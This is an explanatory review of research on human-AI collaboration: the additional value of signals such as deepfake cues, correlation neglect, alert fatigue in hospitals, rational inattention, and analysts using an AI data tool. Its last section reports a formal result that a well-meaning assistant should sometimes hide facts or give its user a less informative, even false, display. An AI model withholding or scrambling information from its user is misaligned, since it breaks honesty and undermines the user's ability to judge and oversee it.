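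The assistant could instead learn the value of *a* from drivers' actions, as the navigation assistant learned its single weight. A car would need different values for conspicuous and inconspicuous objects, for light and dense traffic, and probably for each driver.

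## Deepfake detection and unused information

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, infer what information people have used from their decisions, whereas the researchers studying drivers had to stop the simulation and ask what they had noticed. If people use a piece of evidence, their decisions vary with it. If the evidence could still improve those decisions, people have left some of its value unused, and an assistant could point it out to them.

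### Value beyond the decisions already made

The calculation relies on an ideal decision maker, who knows how often each signal occurs in each state and always picks the decision with the highest expected payoff. Let R(V) be this decision maker's average payoff after seeing signal V, and R(∅) the payoff without any signal. The *information value* of V is

IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

Now suppose the ideal decision maker also sees D, the decisions that people have already made. The additional value of V over those decisions is

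ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

The abbreviation stands for *agent-complementary information value*. The agent is whoever made the decisions, whether a person, an AI or both together.

For example, a moderator sorts 100 videos, of which 50 are fake, and earns a point for each correct answer. A smeared mouth appears in 30 of the fakes, a flickering face appears in 10 others, and neither appears in a real video. The moderator calls a video fake if the mouth is smeared and real otherwise.

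| Signal | Ideal score from the signal alone | Information value | Ideal score from the signal and the decisions | Additional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Smeared mouth | 80 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Flickering face | 60 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

The smeared mouth is the stronger signal, but the moderator already uses it, so pointing it out adds nothing. An assistant should mention the flicker. Horvitz and Barry's value of revealing a reading would lead to the same choice, but calculating it requires a model of the moderator's beliefs, while this approach uses the record of decisions instead.

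R(D) is the score an ideal reader could get using the moderator's decisions, which may differ from the moderator's own score. Suppose the moderator has the rule backwards and calls a video real when the mouth is smeared and fake otherwise. The moderator sorts only 20 videos correctly, but an ideal reader could reverse every answer and score 80. The additional value of the smeared mouth is still zero, although this moderator badly needs to be told what it means. The method can detect when evidence isn't reflected in people's decisions, but not when they consistently misread it.

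Like the search through single engine readings, it can also miss signals that are useful only in combination. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) therefore use the Shapley value, which averages a signal's contribution over all combinations of the other signals.

With real data, nobody knows the exact probabilities. Guo, Wu and colleagues train one statistical model to predict the state from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal, then compare the payoffs of acting on each model's predictions. The result depends on the type of model. In a test on chest X-rays, the estimated value of the same images was 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 with three different types.

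### What viewers of fake videos missed

The deepfake data come from *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). Participants watched a ten-second video of an unknown actor and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. They then saw the estimate of an AI that had won a detection contest and could revise their answer. Participants recruited for the study typically spent three seconds on this step.

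Guo, Wu and colleagues scored each answer d, a probability that the video was fake, as

payoff = 1 − (d − ω)²

where ω is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real video. Always answering 50% earns 0.75. At the other end of their scale is the payoff an ideal decision maker could earn from everything on record: the participants' answers, the AI's predictions and seven features of the videos that Groh and colleagues had labelled by hand.

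| Source | Share of the possible information value |
|---|---|
| AI predictions | About 65% |
| Unaided human decisions | About 15% |
| AI-assisted human decisions | About 30% |

These shares make people look worse than their accuracy does. Recruited participants classified 66% of the videos correctly, and the AI 80%. With this payoff, a verdict that is right with probability p has an information value of about (p − 0.5)², which is 0.026 for the participants and 0.09 for the AI. A 14-point gap in accuracy becomes a ratio of 3.5 to 1 in information value. The sample of videos also favoured the AI, which had classified only 65% of the contest's full set of 4,000 correctly.

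Groh and colleagues' experiment with single videos and AI predictions had 9,492 participants, including the 304 recruits. Guo, Wu and colleagues give the number as 5,524, which is the number of participants in Groh and colleagues' first experiment, where people compared pairs of videos.

People and the AI differed in their use of two of the seven features. A flickering face added much more to people's decisions than to the AI's predictions, so the AI was already using it and people mostly were not. The presence of a person with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's decisions, so people's answers already reflected it. They may have reacted to something else that went with skin colour in these videos, so this does not show that they consciously judged by it. The main sample had only 50 videos, so each feature's value depends on a few dozen cases at most, however many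 people watched the videos.

After seeing the AI's predictions, people left mostly the same features unused, although they made slightly better use of the flickering face. Guo, Wu and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the predictions without processing the information in them. But if people had just copied the AI, their answers would have carried 65% of the possible value, and the flicker would have added as little to their answers as to the AI's. It seems more likely that they often disregarded the predictions or followed them at the wrong times. Groh and colleagues found that wrong predictions often made people less accurate.

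They also found that people with the AI's help were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, which seems to conflict with the 30%. But that result comes from averaging many people's answers to each video, which cancels out much of the individual error.

*Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people's average accuracy was 50.5%, no better than chance. Their accuracy did not vary with the two facial movements that were most informative for the paper's detection model. Of the eight features that helped identify deepfakes, only four were among the 34 that predicted people's answers.

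### How much of the additional value people gain

A signal with a high additional value could help, and Guo, Wu and colleagues checked whether it did. They first used existing data on 1,088 people who answered questions before and after seeing an AI's advice.

| Task | Additional value of the AI's advice | Actual reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
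| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The advice helped most where it could add the most, but the last two tasks swap places when ranked by actual rather than possible improvement. People achieved between 12% and 37% of the possible improvement.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's predictions and guessed again. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on an unfamiliar scale. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%, but the first had more information to add to people's guesses.

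One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which lists how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted price. A third group saw this list with highlights on the facts that contributed most to the AI's additional value. The researchers calculated the highlights from guesses they had collected earlier from other people.

| Average reduction in error, in percentage points | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
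|---|---|---|---|
| AI with six facts | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four facts | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The highlights helped people who had the AI with more to add, and the differences from the other two explanations were significant. People who had the other AI did worse with highlights than without them. The published intervals understate the uncertainty in all these differences because they were calculated as if each person's 12 guesses were independent.

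Additional value poorly predicted which AI would help more. Across all three explanations, the AI with six facts reduced errors by 6.24 points and the other AI reduced them by 5.96, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.555). Participants who saw only a prediction benefited slightly more from the AI that had less to add.

The four-fact AI could only highlight facts that participants had already used in their own guesses. Participants may have given these facts even more weight because the AI highlighted them, but the experiment did not test this.

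### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the fuel-tank operator again hears the pressure alarm and raises the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.9. An assistant connected to the same sensor then reports that its evidence favours a fault by 9 to 1. If the operator treats this as independent evidence, the odds become 81 to 1 and their belief rises to 0.99, although they have learned nothing new. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*.

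Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it does more harm than the assistant's new evidence does good. For squared error and some related measures of loss, they prove that

actual gain = gain to an ideal user − loss from misusing the signal

Here the ideal user starts from everything the person knows, not just their decisions. The second term is never negative, so a signal can be informative and still leave people worse off.

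In their model, the person and the AI each average a number of equally reliable cues about an unknown quantity. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

Let k be the strength of the person's prior knowledge, h the strength of their cues, and a the strength of the AI's cues. Suppose all three are 1, and the person and the AI have ten cues each.

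| Expected squared error | 2 cues shared | 8 cues shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| With the AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.375 | 0.474 |
| With the AI, ignoring the overlap | 0.378 | 0.511 |

With two shared cues, ignoring the overlap does almost no harm. With eight, an ideal user would gain 0.026, but ignoring the overlap loses 0.037, so the person would have done better without the AI. They think they have 20 separate cues when they have 12, so they move too far from their prior estimate. They go two thirds of the way towards the average of the two new estimates, when 53% would be right.

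If more than half of the AI's cues are shared, the AI does harm until its strength exceeds (k + h)(2λ − 1). At an overlap of 0.8, this threshold is 1.2, so the AI would need more than 12 cues to help.

Separate evidence can instead make a signal more useful in combination than alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them, when the other's verdict is unknown, raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the person and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the AI tends to be wrong where the person is right, and vice versa, some strategies for using the AI's predictions guarantee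 an improvement.

### Good evidence that people disregard

People may also give an AI's evidence too little weight. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the overlap model on data from people who answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and answered again. The AI was GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight.

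Double counting was a minor problem here because the estimated overlap was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The data also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely. Low trust in the AI gives some protection too. In the model, once the overlap exceeds 0.5, a weak AI can harm a person who ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight. If the person gives the AI only 28% of the ideal weight, that threshold rises to about 0.86.

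With GPT-4o, giving the AI's answer low weight reduced people's scores. They scored 85.1%, while the AI alone would have scored 88.4%. When the two disagreed, people accepted the AI's answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right accepted the AI's answer 92% of the time and scored 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the participants, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

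An assistant that gives reasons may therefore do better than one that gives only a verdict. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to give reasons, using additional value as the reward. The model reads a text and an existing recommendation, then lists facts from the text. The reward is higher the closer these facts bring an ideal decision maker to the best achievable improvement on the recommendation. If there is nothing useful to add, the model gets the full reward for listing no facts.

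In one test, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The majority opinion of a large group counted as the right answer. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the opinions of one demographic group. Participants were right 49.8% of the time without further help, 60.9% with the selected facts, and 48.2% with direct predictions from another AI, although an ideal user would have gained the most from the predictions.

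Facts drawn from a text that the user can already read would not help that ideal user. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) also prove that an explanation cannot improve an ideal user's decisions if it depends only on the AI's prediction and on facts the user has. Any benefit must come from helping real people use the information they already have. Additional value indicates where there is room for such help, but only an experiment can establish whether a particular highlight or sentence provides it.

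### From a group to one viewer

Additional value is an upper limit on what anyone could gain by combining the signal with the recorded decisions. It may overstate what a real person would gain, as in the four advice tasks, or understate it if the person knows something that the decisions do not reveal. The doctor in the rare-disease example may leave every patient untreated, because even the doctor's own positive finding raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. The recorded decisions are then the same for every patient, and the AI's flag appears to add nothing to them, although it would change the decision for patients the doctor already suspects have the disease. Recording the doctor's probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions would solve this.

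The results also depend on what else was recorded. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared radiologists' reports with five AI models that diagnosed heart problems from the same X-rays. Every model added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports. But software had first reduced each report to a set of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain. If a radiologist described something that the labels left out, the calculation would count it as unused. Similarly, we can't tell from the seven video features whether people missed an unnatural blink, because nobody labelled blinks.

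An assistant also has to decide what to tell one person about one video, and an average over a group can be misleading. Suppose half the moderators notice every smeared mouth, and the other half notice none and call every video real. The additional value of the smeared mouth is 0 for the first half and 30 for the second. Pooling everyone's decisions gives 15, which is wrong for both groups. An assistant that relied on this figure would mention the mouth to every moderator, including those who had already seen it.

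Estimating how each person uses a feature would require many of that person's decisions on cases with known answers. Groh and colleagues' recruits judged about 20 videos each, which is too few if the feature appears in only two or three of them. Even a reliable estimate would describe only a person's habits. It would not show whether a moderator who usually notices a flicker had looked away during a particular one.

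## When help changes how much attention people pay

A moderator who looks away during one video may look away more often if the assistant keeps pointing out flaws they have already seen. Most of the methods so far treat the user's attention as a fixed limit. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model it as rising or falling with each piece of advice. For example, if a car warns of a collision whenever the driver parks in their own garage, the driver learns to ignore the warnings and may then ignore one about a real danger.

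### How engagement rises and falls

In the model, a user makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some unfamiliar. Each time, the assistant either gives advice, which is always correct, or stays silent. *Engagement*, written θ, is the probability that the user follows the advice. A user who doesn't follow it decides as they would have done alone. The outcome then changes θ, and the parameter η controls how quickly:

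| What happened | New engagement |
|---|---|
| Advice, and the user would have been right without it | θ × (1 − η) |
| Advice, and the user would have been wrong without it | θ + (1 − θ) × η |
| Silence, and the user was right | θ |
| Silence, and the user was wrong | θ + (1 − θ) × η |

If θ is 0.8 and η is 0.3, one redundant piece of advice lowers θ to 0.56, and one useful piece raises it to 0.86. Five redundant pieces in a row lower θ from 0.8 to 0.13.

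Suppose the user would be right alone with probability α, and the assistant gives advice every time. Averaging over the two possible outcomes gives

expected change in θ = η × [(1 − α) − θ]

Engagement therefore drifts towards 1 − α, the share of the advice that the user needs. It drifts towards 0.7 for a user who would be right 30% of the time without advice, and towards zero for one who never makes a mistake.

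Silence never lowers engagement, so the assistant can protect engagement by saying nothing during familiar decisions. To stop the household robot GOMA from talking too much, someone had to choose a fixed penalty for it. Here, the penalty for an unnecessary remark is the mistakes the user makes later because they are less engaged. The assistant can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from which decisions turn out right, and it plans several steps ahead.

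In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the context switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. Without advice, the user was always right in the familiar context and right 30% of the time in the unfamiliar one. The user got 91% of decisions right with planned silence, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. A single run depends partly on luck. When Steyvers and Mayer compared many settings, the same user scored 86.6% with planned silence, 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with no advice, so planned silence beat constant advice by three points instead of six.

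| Change from the standard settings | Planned silence | Constant advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| User right 70% of the time in the unfamiliar context | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Context as likely to switch as to stay the same | 77.1% | 76.9% |
| User right 80% of the time in the familiar context | 78.2% | 78.2% |

If the user is right only 70% or 80% of the time in the familiar context, the best plan is to give advice at every step, because the benefit of preventing mistakes outweighs the loss of engagement.

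Oddly, the rule also means that with planned silence, a user who always gets unfamiliar decisions wrong on their own scores 92.8%, more than one who gets 30% of them right. The weaker user keeps listening because they never find advice on those decisions redundant.

Steyvers and Mayer did not test the rule on people. The rule assumes that users can tell when they would have been right anyway, which is hard to know after hearing the answer. It also assumes that the advice is always correct. Someone who knew that would do best to follow it every time, so constant advice fails only because the simulated user tires of hearing what they already know. Real users also have to judge whether the advice is good.

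### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have recorded millions of responses to automatic advice. *Alert fatigue* is the usual name for paying less attention to warnings because there are so many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert as they get used to it.

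Over three and a half years, software gave 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each extra reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% at three reminders per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance was a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats (about the same patient in the same year). The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which counts against desensitisation.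 However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The result for repeats fits Steyvers and Mayer's rule, but low acceptance could instead be causing the repeats. If a clinician declines a reminder, the software may show it again at the next visit.

Newer reviews estimate that doctors override 80% to 90% of drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, even after adjustments had greatly reduced the number of alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated a rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7%.

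A doctor may read an alert and rightly decide that it doesn't matter, so these rates don't measure inattention. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the alerts concern minor problems. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, and that there was no consistent measure of alert fatigue.

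*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, from 2025, has more direct evidence. In its survey, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of alert, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts had probably been achieving little. But the result doesn't show whether physicians then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

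A randomised trial came closer to answering that. Nine intensive care units showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, and staff then gave 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. If the units had already been showing the high-risk alerts, doctors must have responded to them more once the others were gone.

Whether patients benefit from interaction alerts in general is less clear. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The data were consistent with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of such an interaction to a 34% increase.

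Doctors do respond to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with an earlier record of such painkillers and 4% for the others. A doctor who has seen how a patient copes with the drug already has evidence, so the warning adds less.

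The form of an alert may also matter. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, alerts at the "mandatory" level stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while "warnings" stopped 54.2% and "reminders" 1%. The hospital used different levels for different kinds of error, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the level.

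Doctors give each alert very little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system in which pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or 4.8 seconds per alert. Some doctors have stopped paying attention to them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study with 20 junior doctors in Australia, one said that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

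### A price for each bit

That doctor may be making a sensible choice. *Rational inattention*, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims developed, treats attention as something people spend where it is worth most. The user decides how much information to process by maximising

expected payoff − κ × bits processed

The bits are the expected information gain from the user's reading, and κ is the price of each one in effort.

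Suppose an operator is 80% sure that a fuel tank has no fault. They earn 6 points for the right decision and nothing for the wrong one. A log contains enough evidence to settle the question, but they can skim it or leave it closed. The best policy is to read until their confidence in one answer or the other reaches

2^(6/κ) / (1 + 2^(6/κ))

If they are already that confident, they should not read at all.

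| Price per bit | Confidence when they decide | Bits processed | Expected payoff | Payoff minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.61 | 5.91 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 0.22 | 5.33 | 4.90 |
| 3 or more | 80% | 0 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

At a price of 3, the formula gives 80%, which is how confident the operator already was without reading the log. The operator therefore ignores the log, even though it contains the answer.

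The same calculation suggests that useless alerts can lead people to ignore useful ones. Suppose each bit of information a doctor takes in subtracts 2 from their payoff, and the payoffs for deciding whether an alert matters are the same as before. If one alert in five matters, the doctor starts out 80% sure that the next one doesn't. This is below the 88.9% threshold, so the alert is worth reading. If only one in ten matters, the doctor starts out 90% sure and dismisses every alert unread. Removing the useless alerts would make the rest worth reading again. This example treats a missed danger as no worse than a needless response. A doctor who considered it worse would keep reading even when useful alerts were rarer.

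None of the hospital studies estimated the penalty per bit of information, so the theory may explain the dismissals, but these data don't test it. Counting bits also leaves out some of the burden. An alert that the doctor immediately recognises as a repeat carries no information, so the formula gives it no penalty, but it still takes a few seconds to close. Subtracting reading time, as Horvitz and Barry did for the Space Shuttle displays, would include those seconds.

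### When advice replaces the user's own search

People who receive advice can often look for more evidence before they act. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) uses rational inattention to analyze how advice affects this search. In the model, the user hears the advice, updates their belief correctly, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. Chen and colleagues judge the result by the payoff of the final action, without subtracting the user's effort. For example, if the user is a doctor, the patient cares whether the treatment is right, not how long the doctor spent choosing it.

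If there are only two possible states, they prove that advice never lowers this payoff on average. With three states, it can. In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Payoff of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Not treating has a payoff of zero. The doctor can order tests, which reduce the payoff by about 0.69 per bit of information. Without advice, testing is worthwhile because it may reveal a severe case. The tests also identify some mild cases.

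Now an AI tells the doctor, without error, whether the case is severe, and the doctor treats the severe cases. Of the remaining patients, a third have the mild condition and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Telling these two groups apart with certainty would take 0.92 bits, which would subtract 0.64 points, but it would add only a third of a point on average, because treating a mild case earns just 1 point. Partial tests aren't worthwhile either, so the doctor stops testing and leaves these patients untreated.

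| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Payoff minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The decisions get 17.6% worse even though the AI is never wrong and the doctor makes no reasoning errors. The saved effort leaves the doctor better off, but patients do worse on average. In the overlap model, by contrast, the harm came from people counting the same evidence twice.

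Advice can also direct attention to the wrong question. In a second example, a triage nurse sorts patients into three high-stakes categories and one routine category. Advice that a case is probably routine draws the nurse's attention towards that category and away from the distinctions that matter most, though this reduces the payoff by only 0.6%. Chen and colleagues also show that making harmful advice more informative or easier to interpret can reduce the payoff further before it starts to help. An assistant that explains itself well may therefore discourage more checking than one that is hard to follow.

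These results show what could happen, but not how often it does. Some alerts seem to have the opposite effect. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports responses to an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 471 of those cases they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement or review the patient's chart. The alert may have prompted them to check, but these are stated intentions, and choosing one may have been the quickest way to close the window. To find out whether advice makes people check less, researchers would need to count the tests and searches people carry out with and without it.

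### How many options to offer

A user can also shift effort between explaining what they want and looking through what the assistant finds. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this for an AI shopping assistant. The user describes their preferences, the assistant offers n products, and the user picks the best. They maximise

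expected quality of the chosen product − search price × log n − communication price × information in the description

The search term is the logarithm of n because finding the best of n equally promising options takes log₂ n bits. Going from one option to two therefore adds one bit, the same as going from eight to sixteen.

A simplified version shows how the two kinds of effort trade off. Suppose each product is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of n products scores 100 × n/(n + 1) on average. If each bit of search subtracts 6 points, the best number to offer is nine or ten, which leaves a net score of 71. At 12 points per bit, the best number falls to three or four.

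Now suppose the user can first give a description that restricts the assistant to products scoring over 50. If search takes off 6 points per bit, the best number of products to show is again three or four, and the net score is 78 before subtracting the effort of speaking. The description is therefore worth giving if that effort is less than about 7 points.

In the full model, products differ in many features, and the best policy depends on how the assistant uses the user's description of their preferences. An assistant that draws its suggestions at random from its belief about the user's tastes usually does best with a partial description and several options. If describing preferences takes too much effort, the user should say nothing and browse a longer list. For products with 15 features, Dong and colleagues report an ideal list of 15 options, but the exponential growth rate they give,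 0.15 per feature, implies only about nine (e^2.25).

An assistant does better if it can adjust how closely its suggestions follow the user's description. With such an assistant, when there are many features, the user should rely entirely on either describing or searching, whichever takes less effort per bit of information. If that is describing, they should explain carefully and receive one option; otherwise, they should just browse.

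This is theory, without data from shoppers, and the logarithm probably understates the effort that long lists take. Someone comparing twenty detailed reports has to read all twenty, just as someone listening to drone alerts has to wait for each one to end. If effort grew in proportion to the number of options, the ideal list would be shorter.

### Financial analysts with more to read

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026; first released December 2025) measured what happened when AI gave professionals more material in *Generative AI for Analysts*. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added an AI tool called Mercury to its service at no extra charge. Subscribers could ask it questions in ordinary language and have it draw charts. The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. Their sample had 46,853 pairs, each made up of a report and a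 company it covered, from 413 teams of analysts between January 2022 and October 2024.

After the launch, the FactSet reports had 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis, relative to the change in other reports. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

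The decline was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, meaning those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among analysts with lighter workloads. The new reports also contained more conflicting signals about whether earnings would rise or fall, and reports with more of these conflicting signals tended to have less accurate forecasts.

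Xue and colleagues checked whether the material itself had become worse by training a statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' accounts and recent forecasts by other analysts. The model's accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for the analysts with heavy loads. They conclude that the information was still good and that the analysts lacked the attention to process it.

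The study directly measured the content of the reports and the accuracy of the forecasts, but it did not observe attention or record who used Mercury. It treated a citation of FactSet after the launch as a sign of AI use. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later group included many reports by analysts who had not relied on FactSet before. Reports that cited rival data services showed no similar change, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation. The statistical model also had an advantage over the analysts because its training data included results from later years.

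Another possible explanation, besides overload, is that the analysts may have done less research of their own once the tool supplied so much, like the doctor who stopped testing. The statistical model can't rule this out, because its only input was what the analysts wrote down. If they had spent less time questioning a company's managers, for example, their forecasts could have become less accurate while the model's did not.

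The results also conflict with earlier research that found AI tools improved analysts' forecasts, including a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues suggest that general chatbots save attention by summarising text and doing routine work, whereas Mercury gave analysts more to take in. They recommend tools that rank findings and reconcile those that disagree.

Doing more of the processing for the user also has a drawback. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares an AI that reports probabilities with one that has its user's priorities built in. Suppose a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The user should then act whenever the probability is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An assistant could report "27%" and leave the comparison to the user, or just say "act". Gans proves that, under certain conditions, probabilities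 are at least as good for any user who applies the right threshold without effort. They also remain useful if priorities change. If a missed case were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 33%. A user who had been told "27%" could see that they should no longer act, but one who had only been told "act" could not. But if working with probabilities takes enough effort, the simpler message can lead to better results.

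## When a well-meaning assistant would withhold information

An assistant that says only "act" withholds a probability it has already calculated. The usual reason for withholding information is that the user has limited time or attention. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant should sometimes hide a fact even when it has exactly the same goals as the user and showing the fact would take none of the user's time or attention.

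### A shared goal that only the user knows

An *assistance game* is a model of a user and an assistant who receive the same reward, but only the user knows what earns it. For example, both do well if the user gets their preferred computer, but the assistant has to work out from the user's behaviour which one that is.

Early work on these games assumed that both players could see the whole state. In a *partially observable* assistance game, each player has their own observations and may know things the other doesn't. Actions can change both the state and what the other player sees. A player's policy now depends on everything they have seen and done so far. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

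Finding an optimal pair is usually impractical. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the planning as intractable for an assistant that has to respond while the user is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated game, and their reward approaches at least 63% of the best possible. But only the user has private information in that game, so the algorithms don't cover an assistant that knows more than its user. The results of Emmons and colleagues therefore describe ideal players, and a real program may behave differently.

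### When one observation is more informative than another

Emmons and colleagues use an idea from David Blackwell to define hiding precisely. One source is *more informative* than another if someone who has the first could reproduce the second without knowing the state, but not the other way round.

Take a fault sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. Anyone can turn it into a sensor that is right 80% of the time by flipping one reading in eight at random:

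0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8

No procedure turns the 80% readings back into 90% readings, so the first sensor is more informative. Blackwell proved that being more informative in this sense is equivalent to being at least as useful for every decision an ideal user could face.

Many pairs of sources have no ranking that holds for every decision. If one report covers the left engine and another covers the right, nobody could reproduce either report from the other, and which is more useful depends on the decision. If we compared sources by counting bits, one would always rank higher or the two would tie.

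*Observation interference* is an action that gives the user a less informative observation than another available action that has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward. The definition covers false displays as well as missing facts, because scrambling a reading also makes it less informative.

### Why free information should never hurt

In 1967, I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal decision maker never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Withholding information therefore seems pointless. Torsell (2024) reports in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey had made it in an unpublished note.

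Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with an even-odds $1 bet on a horse. Suppose the user gives the horse a 40% chance of winning, so they wouldn't bet. A tipster offers a free forecast, which is equally likely to be a win or a loss. A forecast of a win would raise the user's estimate to 70%, and a forecast of a loss would lower it to 10%. If the user bets only when the forecast is a win, they earn an average of 40 cents per bet, so the forecast is worth 20 cents. A useless forecast would be worth nothing, but it would do no harm, because the user could ignore it.

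The theorem assumes that looking does not affect the outcome, and that the user updates correctly and knows exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow question the last condition with the example of an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions. A glance gives the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the user can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the user will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and lose. The same thing happens at every odd position, and at even positions the user loses a bet on odd. Without looking, the user would value either bet at 50 cents and buy neither.

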